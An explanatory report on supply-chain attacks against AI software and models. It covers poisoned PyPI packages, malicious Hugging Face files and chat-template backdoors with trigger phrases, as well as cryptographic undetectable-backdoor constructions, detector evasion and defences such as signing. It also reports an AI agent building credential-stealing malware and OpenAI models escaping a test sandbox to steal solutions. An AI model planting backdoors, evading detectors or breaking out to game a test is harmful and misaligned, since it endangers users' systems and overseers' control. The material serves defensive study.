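The attack affected PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions. PyTorch kept one of their dependencies, torchtriton, on its own server. The attacker uploaded a package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages, and the installer gave that copy priority. The false package collected information from developers' computers, including SSH keys, which give access to other machines. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) also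 describes the harm as theft of these keys. The package is not known to have changed any model's behaviour.

In December 2024, an attacker exploited the automated build process of Ultralytics, a popular package for detecting objects in images. The project's public source code was clean, but some versions on PyPI contained a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. The attack is not known to have changed any model's outputs.

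On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM is a package that forwards requests to language models from different companies. The attack probably began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its automated build process (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). The attackers had compromised the scanner and probably used it to steal the password or token needed to publish LiteLLM.

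The code in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM, but in version 1.82.8 installing the package was enough for it to run. Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* reports that the malware's targets included keys for language-model services and cloud accounts, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware also gave the attackers a way back into infected systems, according to the OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026). This was a conventional software backdoor rather than hidden behaviour in a model.

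A programming error exposed the malware by making it start new copies of itself until computers crashed, as Trend Micro describes in *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. PyPI blocked the package within hours. None of these accounts reports altered requests or answers, although the malware could have altered both because LiteLLM sits between the user and the model.

The known attacks may have stolen keys and computing power because criminals can use these immediately, while a backdoored model is valuable only to someone who can later exploit it. Investigators may also have missed quieter attacks, since an altered error calculation would not crash anyone's computer. Credential theft can be a first step towards model poisoning, because someone with a company's cloud keys may be able to overwrite its parameter files.

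### Pinned dependencies and reproducible builds

Pinning a dependency means specifying the exact version to install, ideally together with its hash. In the LiteLLM attack, users of the project's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and its dependencies, were safe because the image used pinned versions, according to Integrity360. Anyone who installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and about 16:00 UTC without pinning the version was exposed, including people who got it only because another package depended on it.

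A hash would also have rejected the false PyTorch dependency, because its contents differed from those of the genuine package. But pinning does not show that the chosen version is safe. A developer who pinned LiteLLM 1.82.8 that afternoon would have kept installing the malware for as long as it was available. Pinning also delays security fixes until somebody updates the version number. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* points out that dependency locks and signed packages rarely cover text files such as prompt templates and configuration. An attacker can change an application's behaviour through these files.

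A build is reproducible if independent people using the same source code, tools and settings produce exactly the same file. They can then check whether a published package matches its source. This check would have helped with LiteLLM, because the attackers put the malicious code into the PyPI package and not into the public source code, according to the security companies cited in VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions*. But it would have protected the first users only if somebody had done it before those users installed the package.

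If the source code itself contains Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered error calculation, every untampered build will reproduce it. The same problem arises if everyone uses the same corrupt compiler. Clifford and colleagues trace this concern to Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert malicious code that is absent from the source. Rebuilding with a second, independent compiler may reveal the inserted code, but different compilers also produce different files for harmless reasons. Neither pinning nor reproducible builds would stop the attack by Chen's group, because it uses the official compiler exactly as published.

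## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

The attackers who compromised LiteLLM and PyTorch's dependency used software that AI developers install. Other attackers publish malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, which had almost 3.3 million public model repositories in November 2026. A repository is a folder of files, so users download more than the model's parameters.

| Part of the download | Purpose | What an attacker can do with it |
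|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Compute the answer | Plant a backdoor |
| Configuration | Name the architecture and its settings | Point to malicious code |
| Python code (some models only) | Define an unusual architecture | Run commands on the computer |
| Tokenizer | Turn text into numbers | Change what the network receives |
| Chat template | Format the conversation | Add instructions the user never sees |

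A chat template is a small program that runs before every answer and turns the conversation into a single text for the language model to continue. The model has no built-in way to distinguish speakers, so the template marks what the user wrote, what the model answered and what the operator of the application instructed. Most templates use Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, because they also handle features such as tool use.

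GGUF, the format popular for running models on personal computers, stores the chat template in the same file as the parameters. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that a model's developer typically publishes only the full-precision parameters, and volunteers make most of the GGUF files that people run. A stranger has therefore often had the chance to edit the template.

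Some malicious files attack the computer as soon as someone loads them, and the model inside may not work. Others change the model's behaviour and have no effect until someone uses the model. Antivirus software may recognise a malicious program but miss an instruction that changes a model's answers, because the instruction can be a sentence of plain English.

### Pickle files and safetensors

Many older models store their parameters in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding those objects. The instructions can call almost any Python function, including those that run system commands, so loading a malicious pickle file can give an attacker control of the computer.

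Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed as a replacement, contains no instructions. The file starts with a list of the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of numbers), and the numbers follow. According to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), a report from the security project Malspark, the loading program also rejects a file with extra bytes that belong to no tensor. This prevents an attacker from attaching a program to the end of the file.

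A safetensors file can still hold any of the parameter backdoors described earlier, because a poisoned parameter is a valid number like any other. It could also carry malware. Düzgün cites *EvilModel* (2021), which hid a program in the least significant bits of a model's parameters, although another program would have to extract and run it. Safetensors also covers only the parameters, while the configuration, code and template are in other files.

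The security company JFrog discovered an attack that used several of these files at once, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. On 24 November 2026, a new account published a program for stealing passwords and keys, disguised as a fine-tuned Llama model. The configuration file pointed to the malicious code, which ran before any parameters loaded if the user had allowed the model to run its own code. Two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template was designed to escape the restricted environment in which templates normally run.

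Some of these attacks would have failed on a computer with up-to-date software. PyTorch has blocked such pickles by default since version 2.6, and Hugging Face's library restricts what templates can do. However, some servers run templates without that restriction, and neither protection helps a user who has given the model permission to run code.

JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, built and uploaded the model. The agent exposed itself fourteen seconds after the upload, when it tested the model on its own machine and the malicious code published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list on Hugging Face. Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which had no parameters and triggered no warning on the site. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no victim other than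 the agent, and nobody has identified the person directing it.

Attackers can also ask the user to run a script. In May 2026, a repository made to look like OpenAI's Privacy Filter copied the real model's description almost word for word and included a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows. It was among the site's top trending repositories and showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Claw Times reports that the download count may have been inflated, and that most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository appeared to be automatically generated.

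### Backdoors in the chat template

Fogel and colleagues showed that a template can do harm without escaping its restricted environment. Their attacker adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds. The added lines search the user's latest message for a trigger phrase:

> with the trigger: text for the model = hidden instruction + formatted conversation
>
> without the trigger: text for the model = formatted conversation

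When the input contains the trigger, the template puts the hidden instruction before all other text, in the position that models are trained to treat as instructions from their operator. A clean model will follow it, so the attacker doesn't need to change the parameters. If the trigger is absent, the model receives exactly the same text as it would from the clean template, so tests on ordinary inputs cannot reveal a difference. Replacing the template would remove the backdoor, but fine-tuning the model probably would not if the buyer kept the template.

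The researchers tested 18 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In the first test, the phrase "please answer precisely" activated an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. In the others, "include references if relevant" made the model add a web link chosen by the attacker. The table gives averages over the models:

| Measure | Without the backdoor | Backdoor triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 89.6% | 14.8% |
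| Answers with the attacker's link in plain view | 0% | 90% |
| Answers with the link in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Answers with the link in encoded form | 0% | 67% |

The wrong answers were fluent and confident. One model, for example, named Sydney as the capital of Australia. The effect varied widely between models. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 0.2% for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, but only from 90.0% to 67.6% for Qwen3 with 4 billion. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models better at following instructions are easier to exploit this way, but they have shown only a correlation.

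They repeated the tests on three of the models with four programs that run language models: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. On average, success rates stayed within 5% of the llama.cpp results. This is unsurprising because all four programs run the template before passing any input to the model.

When the model controls an agent, the hidden instruction can cause actions as well as false answers. In one demonstration, an agent bought two items in a mock online shop. The instruction took effect when "Card Number" and "CVV" both appeared, as they do on an ordinary checkout page. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the test card's details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In another demonstration, a coding agent added the attacker's script to a web application when the developer asked it to "make it production ready".

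Fogel's group also used AgentDojo, a set of tests in which agents handle tasks such as banking and travel. The attack succeeded 61% of the time on one model and 69% on another, but only 19% on Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. That model often focused on the user's task or ran out of space before it finished reasoning, so the lower figure doesn't mean it recognised the attack. A defence that marks emails and web pages as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the instruction came from the template. In a second set of tests, another defence cut the attack's success rate on one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks.

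The researchers uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's scanners, which look for threats such as malware and unsafe pickles, raised no warning about the example the researchers documented. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, replied that users were responsible for reviewing what they download.

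### Five malicious models in a scan of 3.3 million

By November 2026, attackers were using malicious templates on Hugging Face. On 26 November, Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by the next day. All five were GGUF models from two accounts.

An account called Mir2k had published two of the files as "uncensored" models, with a Windows program attached to the end of each, after the parameters. Programs such as llama.cpp ignored the addition because they load tensors only from the locations listed at the start of a GGUF file. The templates were clean until 26 November, days after the uploads, when the account replaced them with versions that instructed the model to begin every answer with a certain command.

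Pasting this command into PowerShell, a Windows tool for typed commands, would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. The program would not have run otherwise. It could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take webcam pictures and mine cryptocurrency, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The parameters could be clean, because the model only had to repeat a line of text when instructed. Malspark's tool can remove the program and the malicious template without changing the parameters.

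The other three models were identical copies of a small Qwen model from an account called timdedid. Their template contained a backdoor triggered by the words "What is" in a message. It added a fake system instruction telling an agent to download and run a script, which Malspark could not recover. Such a common trigger makes a backdoor easier to notice but also activates it sooner, which may matter more to an attacker who expects the site to remove the model within days.

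The number of infected computers is unknown. Düzgün's headline refers to "2400+ victims", but Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and a download doesn't mean an infection. Mir2k's models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Copies downloaded before 26 November contained the program but not the instruction that made the model print the command, and even with the later template, a user had to paste the command into PowerShell. The timdedid attack needed an agent with permission to run commands.

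On 28 November, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gave a later count of 2,807 downloads. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by then, but a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama's library, with the malicious template in place.

Templates are easier to check than parameters because people can read them. Users can compare the template in a downloaded file with the one the original developer published, or load the model with a template they have already reviewed. Pillar Security warns that a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains a poisoned one, so the comparison has to use the downloaded file.

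Many companies customise templates for legitimate reasons, so a difference does not prove an attack. Fogel and colleagues suggest scanning for templates that search the user's message for a phrase and then add an instruction, but an attacker could disguise this pattern. They counted only 3,130 distinct templates in about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, so a hub could plausibly review each new one.

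### Whether attackers have poisoned the parameters

An intruder who controlled the hub could corrupt models that people already trust. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the test's solutions, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged. Hugging Face reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. According to its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the intrusion affected five customer datasets but no hosted models.

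There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a real attacker planting a backdoor in the parameters of a released model. PoisonGPT had altered parameters, but it was a demonstration, and nobody has established the cause of DeepSeek-R1's bias. The confirmed attacks through model files have relied on other components or targeted the user's computer. In an earlier example, the security company ReversingLabs found a group of models called nullifAI on Hugging Face. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the models opened a remote connection through which an attacker could send commands to the victim's computer.

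The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that poisoned parameters are rare, because the checks that exposed the other attacks would have missed them. Malspark's tool examines templates and leftover bytes, and a backdoor in the parameters changes neither. Fogel and colleagues also say that backdoors planted during training can evade hub scans, although they tested this only with template backdoors.

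Suppose 100 models with poisoned parameters were in circulation, and each had a 1% chance of having its backdoor found and confirmed. The chance of no confirmed cases would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The real chance of discovery is unknown, so a lack of confirmed cases can't rule out dozens of such models.

There are still reasons to think attackers have mostly avoided planting backdoors in a model's parameters. Doing so used to take expertise, whereas a malicious template takes only a few lines of text. Language models can now plant these backdoors for a few dollars.

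An attacker who uses a backdoor also risks exposing it. If an agent sends files to an unfamiliar address, the connection may appear in network logs, although investigators would still have to rule out a malicious template or web page as the cause. A backdoor that occasionally adds a vulnerability to code would leave much less evidence, because untampered models also write vulnerable code.

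## Whether a buyer can detect a backdoor

The scans that exposed malicious files on Hugging Face would not find a backdoor in a model's parameters, so a buyer who suspects one needs a different test. A good test flags most poisoned models and few clean ones. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can build backdoors so that any test the buyer runs flags poisoned and clean models at practically the same rate. A test that flagged 40% of the poisoned models would also flag about 40% of the clean ones.

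The proof covers every test that runs in a feasible amount of time, but it depends on cryptographic assumptions and on what the buyer can see. One of the paper's constructions hides the backdoor from a buyer who can only send inputs to the model. The other hides it even from a buyer who has all the parameters, but it works only for certain simple networks.

### A backdoor that checks a signature

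In the paper's example, a bank buys a loan classifier from a malicious company. The company then charges applicants to alter minor details of their applications, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves them.

The altered details contain a digital signature. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces signatures, and a public key, which checks them. Each signature fits only one message, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid one. The attacker keeps the secret key and builds the public key into the model, which treats its input as a message w, a desired answer y and a possible signature s:

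> output = y, if s is a valid signature of w and y
>
> output = the clean model's answer, otherwise

On any input without a valid signature, the poisoned and clean models give the same answer. To see a difference, a tester would have to forge a signature, which the scheme makes infeasible. Reading the parameters does not help, because they contain only the public key. Even someone who has collected many triggered applications can't make a new one. In the earlier examples, by contrast, anyone who saw one approved application for $7,013 could copy the trigger.

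The theorem assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. The construction works for any classifier whose input has room for a signature, and an attacker could in principle add a signature check to a language model too. However, a buyer who inspects the network may recognise the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it, though they show that some signature checks fit into a network of only four layers.

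Fine-tuning may not remove this backdoor either. The signature check always outputs "no" on the buyer's data, and a slight change to one of its parameters usually doesn't change that output. The gradients used in training are then zero, so training leaves the check unchanged. The paper also shows how to protect a whole network by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing one parameter can affect only one copy, so the majority result stays the same. But a buyer would probably become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect at all.

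### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The construction that resists inspection applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains only part of a network. For an input x, the network computes

> output = sign of the sum of all wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The program draws the numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ at random and never changes them. Training sets only the weights wᵢ.

A malicious supplier picks a secret list of numbers, k, and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or 1.5. Adding k to the input then shifts each cosine by that many turns, which reverses its sign. The sum changes sign too, and the network gives the opposite answer.

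For example, a network might have two features, with k = (1, 2) and both b values at zero. If the original input is (1, 0), the triggered input is (2, 2).

| g | w | g · k | Cosine for (1, 0) | Cosine for (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.6) | 1 | 1.5 | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| (0.9, −0.2) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.81 | −0.81 |

The weighted sum goes from about 1.31 to −1.31, which turns an approval into a refusal.

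With only two dimensions, a buyer could plot many values of g and see that they fall on parallel stripes. With hundreds of dimensions, the values look random from every direction except that of k, and the buyer doesn't know k. Telling them apart from random values is a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). An efficient way to do this would also solve certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The theorem assumes that at least one of two such problems is too hard even for a quantum computer. It also assumes the trained network doesn't score inputs almost exactly on the border between two answers.

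Under these assumptions, the buyer can't detect the backdoor even with all the parameters, the training data and the random numbers. The supplier can run the agreed training program on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. The paper describes a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ordinary neurons. That backdoor relies on a different assumption, that it is hard to find a small, fully connected group planted in a large random network.

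This backdoor is easier to copy than the one based on signatures. Anyone who sees an application before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other to obtain k, which works on every other input.

All these assumptions are unproved, and a fast enough algorithm could refute any of them. Breaking one signature scheme would not be enough, because the attacker could switch to another. Breaking one lattice-based product would not be enough either, because the assumption concerns the hardest cases of general lattice problems. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, published in September 2026, still relies on the conjecture that CLWE is hard.

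Neither theorem shows that someone can hide a backdoor this well in the parameters of a language model trained in the usual way. That training changes every layer, which could destroy a pattern planted in the initial random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The theorems also don't address how hard it is to find the simpler backdoors that attackers might use.

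A buyer who only rents computing power can guard against a backdoor by supplying the random numbers and demanding a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed program. This is much harder when the buyer is paying for the supplier's expertise and doesn't know what the right program would be.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the four researchers later showed that a buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

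The loan formula can illustrate the principle. Suppose a poisoned copy returns 1,000 instead of 30 for an applicant with an income of 50 and debts of 20. The bank never asks about that applicant. It picks two applications at random and calculates a third, so that the first minus the second plus the third equals the real one:

| Application | Income | Debts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, random | 60 | 25 | 35 |
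| Second, random | 45 | 30 | −10 |
| Third, calculated | 35 | 25 | −15 |
| First − second + third | 50 | 20 | 30 |

Because the formula is linear, the scores combine in the same way as the applications, so the bank recovers the correct score of 30. The attacker can't predict which applications the bank will pick. If the model is right on most inputs, the bank can repeat the calculation with new random applications and take the median.

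The method needs no access to the parameters and makes no assumption about how the attacker built the backdoor. But it makes the strong assumption that the task's correct answers come close to a linear formula, a polynomial or one of certain simple yes-or-no rules, such as a shallow decision tree. Nobody has shown that good answers to questions in English have such a structure. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

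Adding random noise to the input and averaging the answers requires less structure. The 2022 paper proves that this works if the task is smooth enough and the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, or corrupt the model's answers to all inputs near the target.

Practical removal methods have no such proofs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes one called Selective Amnesia. It trains the model on randomly labelled examples until the model loses both its original task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. The report rates the method as promising but warns that defenders can't be certain any model is completely clean afterwards.

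### Reconstructing the trigger

Most backdoors don't use cryptography, and a buyer can try to work out the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse (2019) does this for image classifiers. For each label, it searches for a small change that makes the model give that label to any image. A label that needs an unusually small change is suspicious. In the poisoned digit network from *BadNets*, for example, one bright pixel makes the network give any digit the attacker's label, while another label might require redrawing much of the image.

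TrojAI tested this idea and others on a large scale. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the programme in 2020, and NIST ran the tests. In each round, the organisers trained clean and poisoned models and gave competing teams some of these models to develop detectors with. They kept the rest on their own servers to test the detectors.

The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a detector gives a random poisoned model a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The table shows the best results that Reese and colleagues list for trigger reconstruction in six of the rounds:

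| Type of model | Round | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Judging whether text is positive | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in images | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Recognising malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

A detector's false-alarm rate depends on the score at which the user decides to raise an alarm, so an AUC does not give that rate. Reese and colleagues call false alarms a persistent problem. Clean models can learn shortcuts that work like triggers, such as associating cows with grass. In object detection, some patches fooled clean models more than half the time, while the real triggers that backdoor detectors reconstructed often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time.

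The search can also take too long. Neural Cleanse and similar tools took an average of 50 hours to check one object detector, while the limit in one round was 10 minutes. A method designed for object detectors took a few hundred seconds.

The perfect score on language models, which four teams' detectors achieved, also needs qualification. One of these detectors, BAIT, looks for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. For example, a backdoor might make a model reply "Click this link for more information". Training on that sentence ties each word closely to the next, so the model may complete it after any question once given the word "Click". BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the same continuation keeps appearing. In its developers' own tests on 125 models, about half of them poisoned, its average AUC was 0.98.

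This works only if the attacker wants the model to produce a fixed piece of text. A backdoor that adds a different vulnerability to each program produces no such text. Some poisoned models have no trigger, so trigger reconstruction doesn't apply to them, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out.

In the language-model round, the organisers had also required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time. They later tried the four perfect detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. In a question-answering round, however, weaker backdoors lowered the AUC by a median of less than 0.05. Some attackers might still choose a less reliable backdoor to try to avoid detection.

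### Probes that watch the model's internal activity

A different approach is to wait for the trigger and recognise the model's reaction to it. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested this on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, whose backdoors had survived safety training. The researchers compared a model's internal activity when the answer to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" was "yes" with its activity when the answer was "no". The difference gave them a direction in the model's internal state, and they measured how strongly each new prompt pushed the model in that direction.

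The probe separated prompts that activated the backdoor from those that didn't, with an AUC above 0.99. It worked whether the planted behaviour was insults or vulnerable code, although the researchers built it without any information about the trigger or the behaviour. A buyer can't use such a probe to rule out a backdoor before buying a model, because it can detect one only when a prompt contains the trigger. It is more useful for flagging such prompts while the model is running.

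The result may also depend on how the researchers planted the backdoors. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that simple probes may catch sleeper agents because these models are too simplistic. TrojAI's test teams found that probes had an average AUC of 0.998 when the planted answer in the attacker's training data came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it came at a random later point in the text.

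### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for models whose parameters are public in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. The accompanying paper, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, observes that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner therefore gets the model to produce text without being asked a question and searches the output for recurring phrases.

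Microsoft's scanner then tests each phrase as a possible trigger. According to OffSeq's *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, a real trigger produces an unusual pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another, and makes the output less random. Approximate versions of the trigger often work too.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In a harder test with six models that wrote insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them.

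Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The false-alarm rate matters because poisoned models are probably much rarer on a model hub than in a test set. Suppose one model in 1,000 is poisoned, and a scanner detects 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 90 poisoned ones and 4,995 clean ones, so more than 98% of its alarms would be false.

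The search also depends on the trigger appearing in the memorised text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responded to messages showing an obsession with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without being asked a question, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

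Backdoors written directly into the parameters may be even harder for this scanner to detect. When Hong's group or a language model edits a finished network, the network has no poisoned training examples to memorise. Liu's editing model also made edits to stop near misses such as §§ from activating its backdoor, which would make approximate triggers a weaker clue. Neither group tested its models against Microsoft's scanner, so this is a prediction. The scanner cannot detect malicious chat templates if it examines only the parameters.

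### Attackers who know the test

Researchers who test a detector usually choose the backdoors themselves, and the detector can overfit to the way they make them. In TrojAI's early rounds on image classifiers, detectors that did well in one round often did poorly on models from another. Some teams' later detectors transferred better, but Reese and colleagues still list overfitting among the unsolved problems. No backdoor planted by a real attacker has been confirmed in the parameters of a released model, so nobody can check how well any detector would work outside the laboratory.

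A real attacker can also download a published detector and keep changing the backdoor until the detector misses it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested a detector against attackers who do and don't try to evade it. His method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the parameters, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. When he added the same statistic to the attacker's training objective as a penalty, the method found neither of the two backdoors he tested, at any penalty strength. Both backdoors still worked every time, and the models' clean accuracy did not change.

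In all eight models trained with the penalty, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examines, but a different token had the highest score overall. A defender could examine each place separately, but would then have more candidates to check and probably more false alarms.

Such trade-offs are hard to judge without tests on new backdoors. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that raised false alarms during development, including one over a harmless tutorial on encoding text. According to the paper, fixing one cause of false alarms does not guarantee that the scanner will still catch unknown backdoors.

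## Signing models, recording their origin, and what the law requires

A buyer who cannot reliably test a model for a backdoor can still ask where it came from and whether anyone has changed it since. The buyer can check for changes with a digital signature. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for signing AI models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format.

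### How signing works

The supplier goes through three steps before publishing a model:

1. Calculate a hash of every file, including the parameters, configuration and tokenizer.
2. Write the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. Sign the manifest with a private key and store the signature in a separate file next to the model.

After downloading the model, the buyer uses the matching public key to check that the signature fits the manifest and comes from the expected supplier. The buyer then recalculates each file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. A single signature covers the whole manifest because, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains, signing each file separately would let someone combine genuine files that don't belong together. The check takes time mainly because every file must be read once, but computers can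 hash the pieces of a large model in parallel.

A toy hash shows how this catches a single changed parameter. The hash of the loan formula is the remainder when 7a + 11b + 13c is divided by 101. With a = 2, b = −3 and c = −10, the sum is −149 and the hash is 53. If an attacker changes b to 3, the sum becomes −83 and the hash becomes 18. The signed manifest still contains 53, so the check fails. The attacker can't sign a new manifest containing 18 without the supplier's private key.

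With this toy hash, the attacker could also change c to 16, which brings the result back to 53. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256, which is commonly used for signing and has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

Now suppose the supplier's network already approves every loan for exactly $7,013 when the supplier signs it. The manifest contains the hashes of the poisoned files, so the bank calculates the same hashes and the check succeeds. This is correct because nobody has changed the files since the supplier signed them. A model poisoned through its training data, the training code or an earlier supplier would also pass.

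### Whose signature, and on which files

A valid signature also offers little protection if the buyer doesn't check who signed the model. The publishers of PoisonGPT could have signed their model as "EleuterAI", and only a buyer who noticed the missing "h" would have rejected it. Nor would signing have stopped the Hugging Face account that added malicious templates to its own models, because it could have signed the new versions.

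Attackers can steal private keys, so the signing service Sigstore avoids long-lived ones. It issues a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate belongs to a particular developer or training job, and that a public log records each signature. A company can watch the log for signatures it didn't authorise.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. The paper also advises buyers to check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it. These checks can't detect bits that flip in memory later or a backdoor that a compiler adds.

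Quantization changes the parameter file, so the original signature no longer matches. CoSAI recommends that whoever alters a model sign the new version and link it to the old one. A buyer of a quantized model then knows who converted it, but still has to trust that they changed nothing else.

Signatures often leave out a model's templates and configuration files. Signing everything and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, but in August 2026 the paper described this practice as rare on open model hubs.

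Some large companies sign their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check the signatures on its Granite models. It is unclear how many of Hugging Face's 3.3 million repositories carry a signature. Signing protects buyers from a malicious distributor altering a model only if they check signatures and refuse unsigned models, although CoSAI writes that signing "completely eliminated" this risk.

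### Build records and bills of materials

A signature can cover more than a list of hashes. CoSAI defines a provenance claim as a named party's assertion that a certain process turned certain inputs into the model. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of security guidelines from the software industry, includes a format for such claims. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), records in this format list the system that built the software, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the components it relied on.

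A build record for the bank's network could list the training service and the hashes of the script it ran, the dataset it used and the parameter file it produced. If an employee edited the parameters after training, the released file's hash would not match the one in the record. If someone later discovered malware in a version of a library, the bank could search its records for every model trained with that version.

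The record is reliable only if the system that writes it is secure and its operators are honest. An attacker who controls the training service can sign a false record. An accurate record can also describe a poisoned model, such as one trained with an altered error calculation.

A bill of materials is an inventory of a model's training datasets, parent models and software. It is mainly useful for tracing a problem after someone has found it. If researchers discovered a backdoor in a widely used base model, a company could look up which of its products descend from that model. Two common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. Generating the list takes little work if the supplier keeps good records, but a buyer usually can't tell whether the supplier has left out a dataset.

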